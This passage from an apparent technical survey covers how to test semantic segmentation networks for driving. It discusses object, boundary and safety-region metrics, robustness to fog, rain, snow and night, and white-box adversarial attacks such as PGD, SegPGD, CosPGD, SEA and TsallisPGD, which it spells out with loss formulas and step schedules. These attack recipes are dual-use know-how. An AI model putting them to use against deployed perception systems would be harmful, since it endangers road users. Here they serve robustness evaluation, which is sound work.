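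Clumping also makes a test set much smaller than it looks. The 500 validation images of Cityscapes contain about a billion pixels but, at the dataset's average of seven people per image, only some 3,500 people. A network that missed one person in a thousand would miss only three or four in the whole set, too few to tell it from a network that misses twice as many.

Different networks also tend to fail on the same images. In Wang and colleagues' study, all 15 networks scored lowest on one of the same two Cityscapes images, both from the city of Lindau. Small objects, difficult light and errors in the hand-drawn labels can all contribute to this kind of agreement. A second network may therefore offer less protection against errors than its separate error rate suggests.

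### When a label depends on something else in the scene

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested how much UPerNet, a pixelwise segmentation network trained on 140 classes from ADE20K, depends on context. They cut one object out of a photograph along its hand-drawn mask, and a second network filled the hole with plausible background. They then compared UPerNet's labels for the rest of the image before and after the removal, and counted another class as affected if its IoU changed by more than a set threshold.

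Removing the car affected the road label in 21 per cent of the images that contained both, and the pavement label in 22 per cent. These counts include improvements as well as losses, so they measure sensitivity rather than new errors. In one example, the network produced a pavement that did not exist. Some dependencies were reasonable, because a flowerpot without its plant looks like a bin. Shetty and colleagues argue that traces of the editing cannot explain the results, because most removals had little effect on most classes, while the effect was strong for a few specific pairs of classes.

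The researchers also compared unedited photographs with and without cars, and trained a second version of the network on images from which they had removed objects.

| Photographs | Road IoU, standard training | Road IoU, trained with removals | Pavement IoU, standard training | Pavement IoU, trained with removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a car (258) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Without a car (149) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

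The absence of cars may not explain the whole drop from 0.86 to 0.68, because streets without cars may be harder for other reasons, such as unusual surfaces or narrow paths. The improvement after training with removals suggests that it explains part of the drop. That training also cut the share of affected images to 9 per cent for road and 14 per cent for pavement, though it made pavement labels slightly worse when cars were present.

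Whole-image classifiers depend on context too. Shetty and colleagues trained one to report which objects a photograph contains. In 34 per cent of cases, it scored an image without the object higher than one that kept the object but had something nearby removed. For computer mice, this happened more than 90 per cent of the time, even though its average precision for mice was high, at 0.88. In segmentation, removing an object can change labels far from it, and an attacker can exploit this dependence.

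Hoyer and colleagues developed a way to find which surroundings a label depends on. They replace everything outside an object with a uniform colour, then search for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the network's original score for the object. For the half-mislabelled rider, the label on the legs depended on the bicycle, but the label on the upper body did not. In another photograph, the network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, but labelled it correctly once the surroundings were removed. These single examples show how the failure arises, but they don't measure how often it happens.

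Newer networks show the same dependence. *ContextShift* (2026) changes the backgrounds of COCO photographs and finds that object detectors react to the mismatch. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) compares a convolutional network and a transformer, similar in size and training, that search for images of a given object. Both relied on context far more for small objects than for large ones. If the same holds for segmentation, the labels of distant pedestrians would be the most sensitive to their surroundings.

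The same work found that when the surroundings are blanked out, the blank area itself affects the network's features. This weakens tests that paint over parts of an image, including the one by Shelhamer and colleagues on PASCAL VOC. For this reason, when *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects one by one from driving scenes, it fills the holes with photorealistic background.

An object's surroundings can also lead a model to misclassify it while still outlining it correctly. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,146 test cases made from edited photographs, 593 of them with altered surroundings. One placed a teddy bear in a snowy landscape. When prompted for a "polar bear", SAM 3 returned an accurate mask of the teddy bear with high confidence. This mask would be counted as a success if the score measured only the overlap of outlines.

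### Scores for objects, boundaries and danger

The simplest correction is to give every object the same weight. If the 10,000 person pixels in the earlier example belong to two nearby people of 4,500 pixels each and the missed pedestrian, the average IoU per person is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67, compared with 0.90 when all pixels are pooled. False positives complicate the calculation because a semantic label map does not show which person a wrongly labelled pixel belongs to. Wang and colleagues divide these pixels among the objects of the class in proportion to their size. The Cityscapes benchmark has a similar score, iIoU, which weights each true positive and false negative pixel by the average object size of its class divided by the size of its object, but leaves false positives unweighted. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) instead splits the prediction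 into objects and scores each one separately.

Many datasets lack labels for individual objects, but IoU computed for each image can substitute for a per-object score. On Cityscapes, the two scores were within a point of each other for most of the networks that Wang and colleagues tested. Results from different papers may not be comparable, because papers treat absent classes differently. If an image has no bus and the network labels a few pixels as bus, Wang and colleagues leave bus out of that image's average and count the pixels only against their true class. An older rule gives bus a zero. The same DeepLabV3+ network scores 70.2 under the first rule and 56.1 under the older one. The older rule exposes invented objects, but it gives bus the same zero whether the network mislabels three pixels or invents a whole bus.

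The choice of score also affects which improvements show up. Wang and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ once with cross-entropy alone and once with an added loss that approximates the per-image IoU. The added loss raised the per-image score from 67.6 to 70.5 per cent, but pooled mIoU, the benchmark score, rose only from 80.7 to 80.8.

Panoptic quality and average precision count whole objects as found or missed. To compute average precision, a tester ranks the predicted objects by confidence and measures what share of them is correct as the list grows to include more of the true ones. Cityscapes averages the result over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. Both scores penalise invented objects, but they require a network that separates individual objects. Even at the lowest threshold, they also treat an overlap of 0.49 as a complete miss, although detecting half a pedestrian would probably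 be enough to make a car brake.

Boundaries need their own score, such as the one Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021) propose in *Boundary IoU*. They compute IoU using only each region's pixels, true or predicted, within a distance d of that region's outline. For Cityscapes, they suggest a d of 0.5 per cent of the image diagonal, or about 11 pixels. The car and the pedestrian with outlines three pixels too small then both score about 0.6, because the strip covers only the rim of the car but all of the pedestrian. In a test on Cityscapes, they reduced correct object masks to 28 by 28 cells and enlarged them again. Average precision for large objects was 91.4 per cent with ordinary IoU and 55.9 per cent with the boundary version, while small objects scored 98.4 per cent with both.

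Boundary IoU ignores the interior of large objects because it counts only pixels within a distance d of an object's outline. A ring d pixels wide can therefore get a perfect score against a solid disc, so Cheng, Girshick and colleagues recommend using the lower of Mask IoU and Boundary IoU. Boundary IoU also doesn't distinguish between errors at the edge of a treetop, which are harmless, and errors at the edge of a kerb.

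Scores can easily account for distance if the dataset records it. Cityscapes reports average precision separately for objects within 50 and 100 metres. An early baseline scored 4.6 per cent overall, 7.7 per cent within 100 metres and 10.3 per cent within 50. But with a fixed radius, a person in the car's lane still counts the same as one behind a fence.

Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, take account of both the position and the clustering of errors. Their procedure has three steps:

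1. Ignore errors outside a critical region, which in their test is the bottom centre of the image, with 70 per cent of its height and 60 per cent of its width.
2. Ignore errors on the edge of an object if the network chose the class on the other side of that edge.
3. Report the image as unsafe if any square of at least 20 by 20 pixels contains errors in half or more of its pixels.

The third step has to include larger squares, because errors can be sparse in every small square but dense in a larger one made up of several. Of the two Cityscapes images that Cheng, Knoll and Liao present, the one with a pixel accuracy of 0.86 was classed as unsafe and the one with 0.84 as safe. These two images illustrate the idea but do not show that the verdicts match real danger.

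With these thresholds, the test can also pass an image in which the network missed a pedestrian completely. A pedestrian 9 pixels wide and 25 high fills at most 180 of the 400 pixels in a 20 by 20 square, or 45 per cent, which is too few to fail the image. The researchers suggest using tall, narrow windows to catch such errors. They count all wrong labels equally, though a tester could give more weight to labelling a car as sky than to labelling it as a bus.

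No single score covers all the failures, so a safety test needs several, reported for each class and with the worst cases shown separately. In the table, "confusion matrix" means a count of how many pixels of each true class received each label.

| Failure | How it shows | Score that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted boundary | An outline is a few pixels too wide, too narrow or displaced | Boundary IoU |
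| Missed small object | A distant person has the label of the road or wall behind | IoU per object; panoptic quality |
| Invented object | A patch of person or car appears on an empty road | Panoptic quality; average precision |
| Mixed labels in one object | A rider's legs are rider and the upper body is person | IoU per object, with a confusion matrix |
| Road confused with pavement | The road label spreads over the kerb, or the reverse | IoU of each of the two classes; test for dense errors in the critical region |
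| Neglected rare class | The network seldom or never outputs the class | IoU of each class; mIoU |
| Dependence on context | The pavement label changes when a car disappears | Change in IoU between the original and an edited image |

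## Testing in rain, fog, snow and darkness

Cityscapes scores measure accuracy on dry roads in daylight, because both the training and the test images come from such conditions. A car also has to drive at night and in bad weather. A distribution shift, which is a difference between the training images and those a network processes later, can greatly reduce accuracy. In *LiDSeg*, Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026) report that simulated dense fog reduced the mIoU of DDRNet, a compact real-time network, from 77.8 to 56.1 per cent, and that of BiSeNetV2 from 69.1 to 54.2. A network's own confidence is a poor warning of errors, because deep networks are often confident when they are wrong. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge (2023) notes that a shift makes this worse.

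Testers measure how much accuracy a network loses in rain, fog, snow or darkness by taking one trained on clear images and scoring it, without retraining, on images of those conditions. The test images can be real recordings or clear photographs altered by a program.

### Synthetic corruptions

The usual set of altered images, Common Corruptions, was first built for whole-image classifiers. It has 15 types, each at five levels of severity:

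- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and brightness
- contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Because the corruption doesn't change the scene, the tester can reuse the original label map and attribute any drop in the score to the corruption. Elastic distortion is a partial exception. It doesn't change the correct label for a whole image, but it moves the outlines of objects, so a segmentation test is slightly unfair unless the tester distorts the label map too.

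The list contains neither rain nor darkness. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, and the fog corruption spreads haze over the picture without regard to distance. Foggy Cityscapes, the dataset on which DDRNet lost 22 points, simulates fog more realistically. An object at distance d keeps a fraction

t = e^(−βd)

of its original colour and takes the rest from the fog. In the densest version, β is 0.02 per metre, so an object keeps 82 per cent of its colour at 10 metres, 37 per cent at 50 and 14 per cent at 100. The fog therefore affects distant pedestrians most, and these are already small in the image.

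### Real recordings

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains real images of fog, rain, snow and night, labelled with the 19 Cityscapes classes. The "correspondences" are clear-weather images of the same places. The dataset has 1,600 training, 406 validation and 2,000 test images (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026, *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*). The validation set has 100 images each for fog, rain and snow and 106 for night (*Set Pivot Learning*, 2025). These are enough to rank networks roughly, but far too few to estimate how often a network misses a pedestrian in the dark.

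Real recordings also make it harder to isolate the effect of the weather. Traffic changes between two visits to the same street, and Leta and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to record perfectly matched clear and adverse images. ACDC's four conditions also show different scenes. Some networks score higher on its fog images than on its clear ones, probably because the foggy scenes are easier. Comparing two networks in the same condition is therefore safer than comparing one network across conditions. ACDC's overall score pools the pixels of all conditions, so a network can have a decent overall score and still perform poorly at night.

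### SemSegBench

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), from the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 76 trained segmentation networks and four datasets: ADE20K, Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ACDC. Each combination of architecture, encoder and training dataset counts as a separate network. The designs range from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023), so the latest pretrained encoders are missing.

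The benchmark reduces 2,052 evaluations to two worst-case measures. The first, the Generalization Ability Measure, is the lowest mIoU under any of the 15 corruptions:

GAM₃ = min over corruptions c of mIoU(c)

The 3 in GAM₃ is the severity level. A network that scores 70 per cent under 14 corruptions and 20 per cent under the last has an average of 66.7 per cent but a GAM₃ of 20. The low score is a useful warning, although the corruption that sets the minimum may be one that seldom occurs in images from a car's camera. Like ordinary mIoU, GAM₃ also may not reveal that the network has missed a single pedestrian.

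The second, the Reliability Measure, is a network's lowest mIoU under three adversarial attacks. Each attack runs for 20 steps and can change each colour value by at most 8 grey levels. Almost every network scored close to zero, so the measure was hardly useful for ranking them. The researchers therefore repeated the attacks with a limit on the overall size of the change instead of on each colour value, and the networks' scores then differed more clearly.

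Only one of the three attacks could be used on Mask2Former, because the other two need a separate loss for each pixel. Mask2Former seemed slightly more robust than the other models, but a longer attack with a budget of 2 reduced its score on ADE20K to 0.35 per cent, below the 3.8 per cent of a small SegFormer. The researchers concluded that it was harder to attack rather than more robust.

Accuracy on clean images has risen faster than robustness to corruptions or attacks. InternImage was the most robust to corruptions but still lost a lot of accuracy, while DeepLabV3 did poorly. Having more weights improved robustness only moderately. Robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks were weakly linked, and only under the alternative limit, so a good result in simulated snow is weak evidence of resistance to attacks.

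Networks with transformer encoders withstood corruptions better than those with convolutional encoders. However, SemSegBench lists InternImage among the transformers, even though it is built from a flexible form of convolution. The transformers in the comparison are also mostly newer and were trained differently.

Loiseau and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they tested 40 Cityscapes-trained networks on two sets of images unlike the training data, one of real photographs and one made with an image generator. DeepLab and the transformer SegFormer scored almost the same on Cityscapes, at 80.8 and 80.9 per cent, but SegFormer did better on the photographs (57.3 against 45.0) and on the generated images (43.9 against 40.7). SETR, another transformer, scored lowest of the three on Cityscapes, at 76.9 per cent, but highest on the photographs (61.7) and the generated images (46.5).

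The main findings of SemSegBench come from ADE20K, which mixes indoor and outdoor photographs. Models' accuracy on clean images correlated strongly between ADE20K and Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, but their scores under the worst corruptions correlated only weakly. A car maker should therefore test on street images rather than rely on a ranking from general photographs. On Cityscapes, larger networks tended to do slightly better under most corruptions.

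### Whether synthetic corruptions predict real weather

A companion study by Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how networks trained on Cityscapes scored on synthetically corrupted Cityscapes images and on ACDC. The researchers used severity level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. A correlation of 1 would mean that a straight line predicts the ACDC scores perfectly from the synthetic ones, and 0 would mean that it does not help at all.

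| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | ACDC overall | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The worst-corruption score, GAM₃, predicted the ACDC results slightly better than the average did. Synthetic snow predicted results well even though it looks quite different from real snow. Synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The brightness corruption predicted performance at night poorly, which is less surprising because it lightens the image.

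Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions can replace real-world recordings for comparing networks. That is reasonable for a first selection, but a correlation of 0.759 leaves about 42 per cent of the variation between networks unexplained. The correlation also reflects only relative performance. Two networks could rank in the same order in both tests and still perform unacceptably at night, so a safety case still needs real night recordings.

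### How much of the night gap large pretrained models close

The best recent results come from networks that keep a large pretrained encoder frozen and train only small additions. REIN inserts trainable modules into such an encoder. SIFR, by Bai and colleagues, combines DINOv2 with CLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions. The table gives mIoU in per cent for networks that all learned segmentation from Cityscapes, with no ACDC images in training.

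| Network | Encoder | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | convolutional | 64.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 | 24.3 |
| HGFormer (2023) | transformer | 69.9 | 72.0 | 68.6 | 52.7 |
| CMFormer (2024) | transformer | 77.8 | 67.6 | 64.3 | 33.7 |
| REIN (2024) | large pretrained | 79.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 55.9 |
| FADA (2024) | large pretrained | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 57.4 |
| SIFR (2026) | large pretrained | 83.7 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 57.9 |

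Night scores have more than doubled since RobustNet, but SIFR still scores 16 points lower at night than in its next-worst condition. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) reports 78.6 per cent on ACDC's clear images for a version of REIN that had also trained on clear ACDC images. With that as the daytime score, RobustNet falls 54 points short at night and SIFR 21, so the day–night gap has shrunk by about three fifths. RobustNet's own daytime score is probably lower than REIN's, so this estimate probably overstates the improvement.

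Most of this progress had already come with HGFormer, and the large pretrained encoders added only about 5 points at night. REIN's encoder has about 300 million weights, roughly as many as the large EoMT's encoder, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement is possible on a car's own computer.

### More data, augmentation or adaptation

A developer whose network fails at night can record and label night images, alter existing images to look like night, or adapt the network with unlabelled night recordings. The first option is expensive because people have to label the images by hand.

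Shapiro and colleagues at Bosch compared simple augmentation with synthetic weather images on the same network. They started from REIN, trained on Cityscapes and ACDC's clear images, and continued training with different additions. Simple augmentation alters existing images, for example by darkening them, shifting their colours or blurring them. A driving simulator followed by image generators produced the synthetic weather images, and this training set also included the simple augmentations.

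| Added training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| Simple augmentation | 78.2 | 83.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 60.6 |
| Synthetic weather images | 81.7 | 83.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Real, labelled adverse images | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |

Simple augmentation raised the night score by 2.8 points, almost two thirds of the 4.3 points gained from real labelled images. The elaborate synthetic images added nothing further at night, but they improved the score in clear weather. In rain and snow, real images were much better than either substitute. The day–night gap remained large with every option, and was still almost 17 points after training on labelled night images. ACDC has only about 400 labelled night images for training, so a larger set might raise the score further.

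Adaptation uses unlabelled images of the new condition, which a fleet of test cars can record cheaply. Usually, a "teacher" copy of the network labels these images, and the network trains on them together with its original labelled images. The teacher's weights are gradually updated towards the network's. The teacher's labels have less influence on training when few pixels have high-confidence labels. However, if the teacher labels dark pedestrians as road with high confidence, the network may learn the same mistake. Many versions also hide patches of the image so that the network learns to infer what they contain from their surroundings, which could increase the dependence on context that makes its labels fragile.

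*Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 72.9 per cent on the ACDC test set for a network adapted from Cityscapes to ACDC's unlabelled images. Shapiro and colleagues list 77.6 per cent for REIN, which needs no ACDC images. The two methods use very different encoders, so the gap shows the value of pretraining more than any weakness of adaptation.

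In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) used the same network, with a DINOv2 encoder, throughout and varied the labelled data. They treated Cityscapes, their target dataset, as unlabelled.

| Labelled training data | mIoU without adaptation (%) | mIoU with adaptation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One synthetic dataset | 71.8 | 79.8 |
| Three synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 81.5 |
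| One real dataset | 77.7 | 80.3 |
| Three real datasets | 83.0 | 82.7 |

Training on three real datasets instead of one raised the score by 5.3 points, twice the gain from adaptation with one dataset. With three datasets, adaptation brought no further gain. It helped again when the developers had a few labels from the target. With 186 labelled Cityscapes images, adaptation raised the score from 83.5 to 84.7 per cent, the same as training on all 2,975. However, daytime Cityscapes is an easy target. Englert and colleagues see adaptation as a fallback for large shifts without labels, and a first deployment at night could be such a case.

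Small networks can also gain a lot from training for a particular condition. Leta and colleagues add a second, small encoder and train it partly to reconstruct the clear image from a foggy one. They discard the reconstruction part afterwards, so the finished network gains only 1.9 to 3.1 million weights and still runs in real time on a Jetson AGX Orin. The accuracy lost in dense simulated fog shrank to between 2.5 and 2.8 points, but the training images contained the same kind of simulated fog. After further training on ACDC's labelled images, one version reached 75.1 per cent on the ACDC test set, about the same as a much larger convolutional network. The design relies on weather disturbing the network's channels in similar ways. Leta and colleagues measured a correlation between channels above 0.8 for fog, rain and snow but only about 0.5 at night, so the method is least suited to night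 scenes, where networks need the most help.

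## Testing against worst-case image noise

After rain and darkness, the next test uses adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image designed to make the network mislabel it. In a white-box attack, the tester uses the network's weights to compute a perturbation that lowers accuracy as much as possible. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success. Testers use attacks that are both white-box and untargeted to estimate a network's worst case, meaning the lowest accuracy that any perturbation within a set size limit could cause.

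An attack can give only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. If one attack lowers pixel accuracy to 40 per cent, the true worst case is 40 per cent or less, because a better attack might find a more harmful perturbation. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the search may have been poor. For several years researchers tested segmentation networks with attacks designed for whole-image classifiers, and some concluded that certain segmentation networks were naturally robust.

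### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks of this kind build on projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone, works out how the loss changes with each colour value of the image, and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, write one step as

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) )

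Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps, y is the correct label map, and L is the loss, usually the average cross-entropy over all pixels. The gradient ∇ₓL contains the slope of the loss with respect to each colour value. The sign function reduces each slope to +1 or −1, so every value moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value.

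Suppose a red value starts at 110, the budget is 8 grey levels and the step size is 2. If the slope stays positive, the value rises to 118 in four steps and remains there. If the slope then turns negative, the value drops to 116 at the next step. Slopes change as the image changes because the network is not linear, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step as large as the whole budget. It needs much less computation, but it would find the best perturbation only if the loss were a linear function of the image.

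### One perturbation for half a million labels

To save memory, testers often shrink Cityscapes images to 1024 × 512 pixels. The attacker then has 524,288 labels to change, one per pixel, using a single perturbation of about 1.6 million colour values, or three per label. Against a classifier with a 224 × 224 input, the attacker has about 150,000 values with which to change one label.

For a classifier, a higher loss means that the image is closer to a wrong label. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *SegPGD* that this does not hold in segmentation. The total loss can keep rising because pixels that are already wrong become more confidently wrong, even though no more pixels change label.

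Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, saw a related effect with ordinary PGD on Cityscapes. The attack often made the network assign the same wrong class to every pixel of an image. On the other images, only a few pixels were misclassified.

### Why cross-entropy is a poor objective

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains why PGD concentrates on the wrong pixels. At one pixel, let u_k be the network's score for class k, p_k the probability that softmax computes from the scores, and y the correct class. The loss is −log p_y, and its slope with respect to each score is

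∂L/∂u_y = p_y − 1, and ∂L/∂u_k = p_k for every other class k

The squared length of this gradient is therefore

‖∇L‖² = (1 − p_y)² + Σ p_k², summed over the wrong classes

The wrong classes share a total probability of 1 − p_y. Their sum of squares is smallest when they share it equally, which gives (1 − p_y)² / (K − 1) for K classes. Hence

‖∇L‖² ≥ K/(K − 1) · (1 − p_y)²

Croce and colleagues prove this lower bound and an upper bound, and both grow as p_y falls. The more confidently the network misclassifies a pixel, the more that pixel influences the next step of the attack.

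If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 at one pixel and only 0.01 at another, the lower bound puts the lengths of their gradients in a ratio of 0.05 to 0.99, or about 1 to 20. The exact ratio depends on how the wrong classes share their probability, but with 19 classes it lies between 1 to 14 and 1 to 27. The effect on the image also depends on how strongly each colour value influences each score, which this calculation leaves out. But if a colour value affects many pixels equally, one pixel that is already wrong can outweigh nineteen that the attacker still has to change. PGD keeps only the sign of the combined slope, so the nineteen may have no effect on that step.

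The loss 1 − p_y can reverse this imbalance, because its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y. The two contributions become 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, or about 5 to 1 in favour of the correctly classified pixel. This loss is also closer to the attacker's goal, because its sum over the image is the expected number of errors if each pixel's label were drawn at random from the network's probabilities. It belongs to the Tsallis family of losses, which researchers came to only after trying several other remedies.

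### SegPGD and CosPGD

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues introduced, splits the loss into two sums, one over the pixels that are still correct and one over those that are already wrong:

L = (1 − λ) · Σ_correct Lᵢ + λ · Σ_wrong Lᵢ, with λ = (t − 1) / 2T

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. In a 20-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, so only correct pixels count. By step 11 it has risen to 0.25, which gives correct pixels a weight of 0.75 and wrong ones 0.25. At the last step the two weights are almost equal.

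Keeping λ at 0 throughout works less well because the attack then ignores pixels the network already mislabels, and later changes to the image can accidentally make them correct again. An earlier attack, Dense Adversary Generation (2017), has this weakness. Gu and colleagues found that SegPGD with the gradual schedule made the network mislabel more pixels than PGD did in the same number of steps.

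Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to the hard split between correct and wrong. A pixel near the boundary between two classes may flip back and forth, and its weight jumps each time. Their attack instead weights each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the network's probabilities and the correct answer, which is a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. This weight works out as

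w = p_y / √(Σ p_k²), summed over all classes

If one wrong class has all the remaining probability, the two example pixels have weights of 0.999 and 0.010. The weight changes smoothly as a pixel moves from correct to wrong, so the attack direction fluctuates less from step to step.

On PASCAL VOC, with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels, 100 steps of PGD reduced the mIoU of DeepLabV3 to 6.79 per cent. SegPGD reduced it to 2.69 per cent and CosPGD to almost zero. One example image shows why CosPGD reduced it further. PGD and SegPGD caused most of the picture to be labelled as a class that was really present in one region, so that region stayed correct. CosPGD changed the labels there too.

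A weak attack can make the less robust of two networks look more robust. After three steps of SegPGD, PSPNet, a widely used pixelwise network, seemed more robust than DeepLabV3, but from five steps onwards the order was reversed. Agnihotri and colleagues found that with CosPGD, DeepLabV3 already seemed more robust after three steps.

Maag and Fischer arrived at a similar remedy in a different way. They set a pixel's loss to zero once the network assigned it a wrong class with a probability of at least 75 per cent. Pixels that are only narrowly wrong still count towards the total loss, which makes them less likely to become correct again. This raised the share of mislabelled pixels under PGD by up to 62.5 percentage points.

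Maag and Fischer also tried giving more weight to pixels the network was uncertain about, since those labels should be the easiest to change. This helped less than the zeroing rule, and combining the two brought no further gain. They report that a simple iterative attack with the zeroing rule came close to the ALMAProx attack in 3 to 5 per cent of its running time.

### Bounded losses and an attack on mIoU

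Croce and colleagues replace the cross-entropy loss or cut off part of it. One of their losses is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that can never exceed log 2. From their derivation, its gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

½ · p_y · log((1 + p_y) / p_y)

This factor approaches zero as p_y does, so a pixel that the network misclassifies with high confidence contributes almost nothing to the sum. The same property would harm training, because the network would learn least from its worst errors.

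Their second loss, masked cross-entropy, ignores a pixel once the network misclassifies it. As with SegPGD when λ is fixed at 0, such pixels may become correct again. Masked cross-entropy still lowered pixel accuracy more than any other single attack in 11 of 18 comparisons, mostly at larger budgets. Croce and colleagues suspect that a large budget pushes misclassified pixels so far from the class boundary that they seldom become correct again. At small budgets, many misclassified pixels stay close to the boundary, and the Jensen-Shannon loss, which still gives them some weight, tends to work better.

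A third loss targets mIoU. Attacking this score directly is impractical, because it pools pixel counts over the whole test set, and the effect of changing one image depends on all the others. Croce and colleagues therefore attack an upper bound. Leaving the false positives out of the denominator of IoU can only make the fraction larger, so for each class c

IoU_c = TP_c / (TP_c + FP_c + FN_c) ≤ TP_c / (TP_c + FN_c) = TP_c / N_c

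where N_c is the number of pixels that truly belong to the class. The right-hand side is the accuracy for that class. Averaging over all C classes, and splitting the true positives by image i, gives

mIoU ≤ (1/C) Σ_c TP_c / N_c = (1/C) Σᵢ Σ_c TP_{c,i} / N_c

The last expression is a sum of separate contributions from each image, so an attacker can lower it one image at a time. Each correct pixel has weight 1/N_c. If the dataset has a hundred times as many road pixels as bicycle pixels, a correct bicycle pixel counts a hundred times as much as a correct road pixel. Croce and colleagues estimate N_c from the training images and include these weights in the masked cross-entropy loss.

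The bound can be loose. If a network finds all 1,000 pixels of a class but also labels 1,000 other pixels as that class, the class accuracy is 100 per cent but the IoU is only 50 per cent. But if an attack drives the bound to zero, mIoU must be zero too. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, this loss produced the lowest mIoU of any single attack.

The three losses together form the Segmentation Ensemble Attack, or SEA. The attack runs for 300 steps with each loss, using an automatic step size and a shrinking budget. For a final budget of 8 grey levels, it spends 90 steps at 16, 90 at 12 and 120 at 8. Shrinking the budget helps the search escape places where it would otherwise get stuck, and it generally worked better than running longer or restarting from new random points.

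The tester then keeps the most damaging result. For pixel accuracy, the tester chooses the worst of the three perturbations for each image. For mIoU, the most damaging choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others, and checking every combination would take too long. SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU overall. It then goes through the images in random order, switching to another attack wherever that lowers the score, until no switch lowers it further. This usually takes five to ten rounds.

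Croce and colleagues tested SEA on a normally trained UPerNet that had an mIoU of 77.2 per cent on PASCAL VOC before the attack. With perturbations limited to half a grey level, SegPGD reduced the score to 18.6 per cent and SEA reduced it to 8.6 per cent.

All of SEA's attacks rely on gradients, so a network with uninformative gradients could appear robust when it isn't. A black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs, might reveal this weakness, but Croce and colleagues left the design of an efficient one to later work.

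### TsallisPGD

TsallisPGD makes the emphasis on correct pixels adjustable. Its loss is

L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

With q = 0, this is the loss 1 − p_y from the earlier calculation. As q approaches 1, it turns into cross-entropy. The gradient is always the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^(1−q). By the lower bound, its length is then proportional to p_y^(1−q) · (1 − p_y), which is largest at

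p_y = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

With q = −2, pixels whose correct class has a probability of 0.75 have the most influence. This probability is 0.5 with q = 0 and moves towards 0 as q approaches 1.

The next table compares the two example pixels under each of these losses. The values are lengths calculated from the lower bound, leaving out the factor they all share. For CosPGD, the calculation treats the cosine weight as fixed within a step.

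| Loss | Correct pixel (0.95) | Wrong pixel (0.01) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.050 | 0.990 | 1 : 20 |
| SegPGD, step 1 of 20 | 0.050 | 0 | correct pixel only |
| SegPGD, step 11 of 20 | 0.038 | 0.248 | 1 : 7 |
| CosPGD | 0.050 | 0.010 | 5 : 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.017 | 0.023 | 1 : 1.3 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.050 | 0 | correct pixel only |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.043 | 0.000001 | 43,000 : 1 |
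| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 5 : 1 |

By the middle of its run, SegPGD again gives a misclassified pixel far more influence than a correctly classified one, which may explain why it performs worse than later attacks. The Jensen-Shannon loss comes closest to giving the two equal influence.

Matyasko and colleagues found that no single value of q was best for every dataset, network and budget. Their attack therefore raises q steadily from −2 to 1. It starts by targeting pixels that the network labels correctly and confidently, and ends by using ordinary cross-entropy. They chose this schedule from six candidates using a separate set of images and kept it unchanged for all tests.

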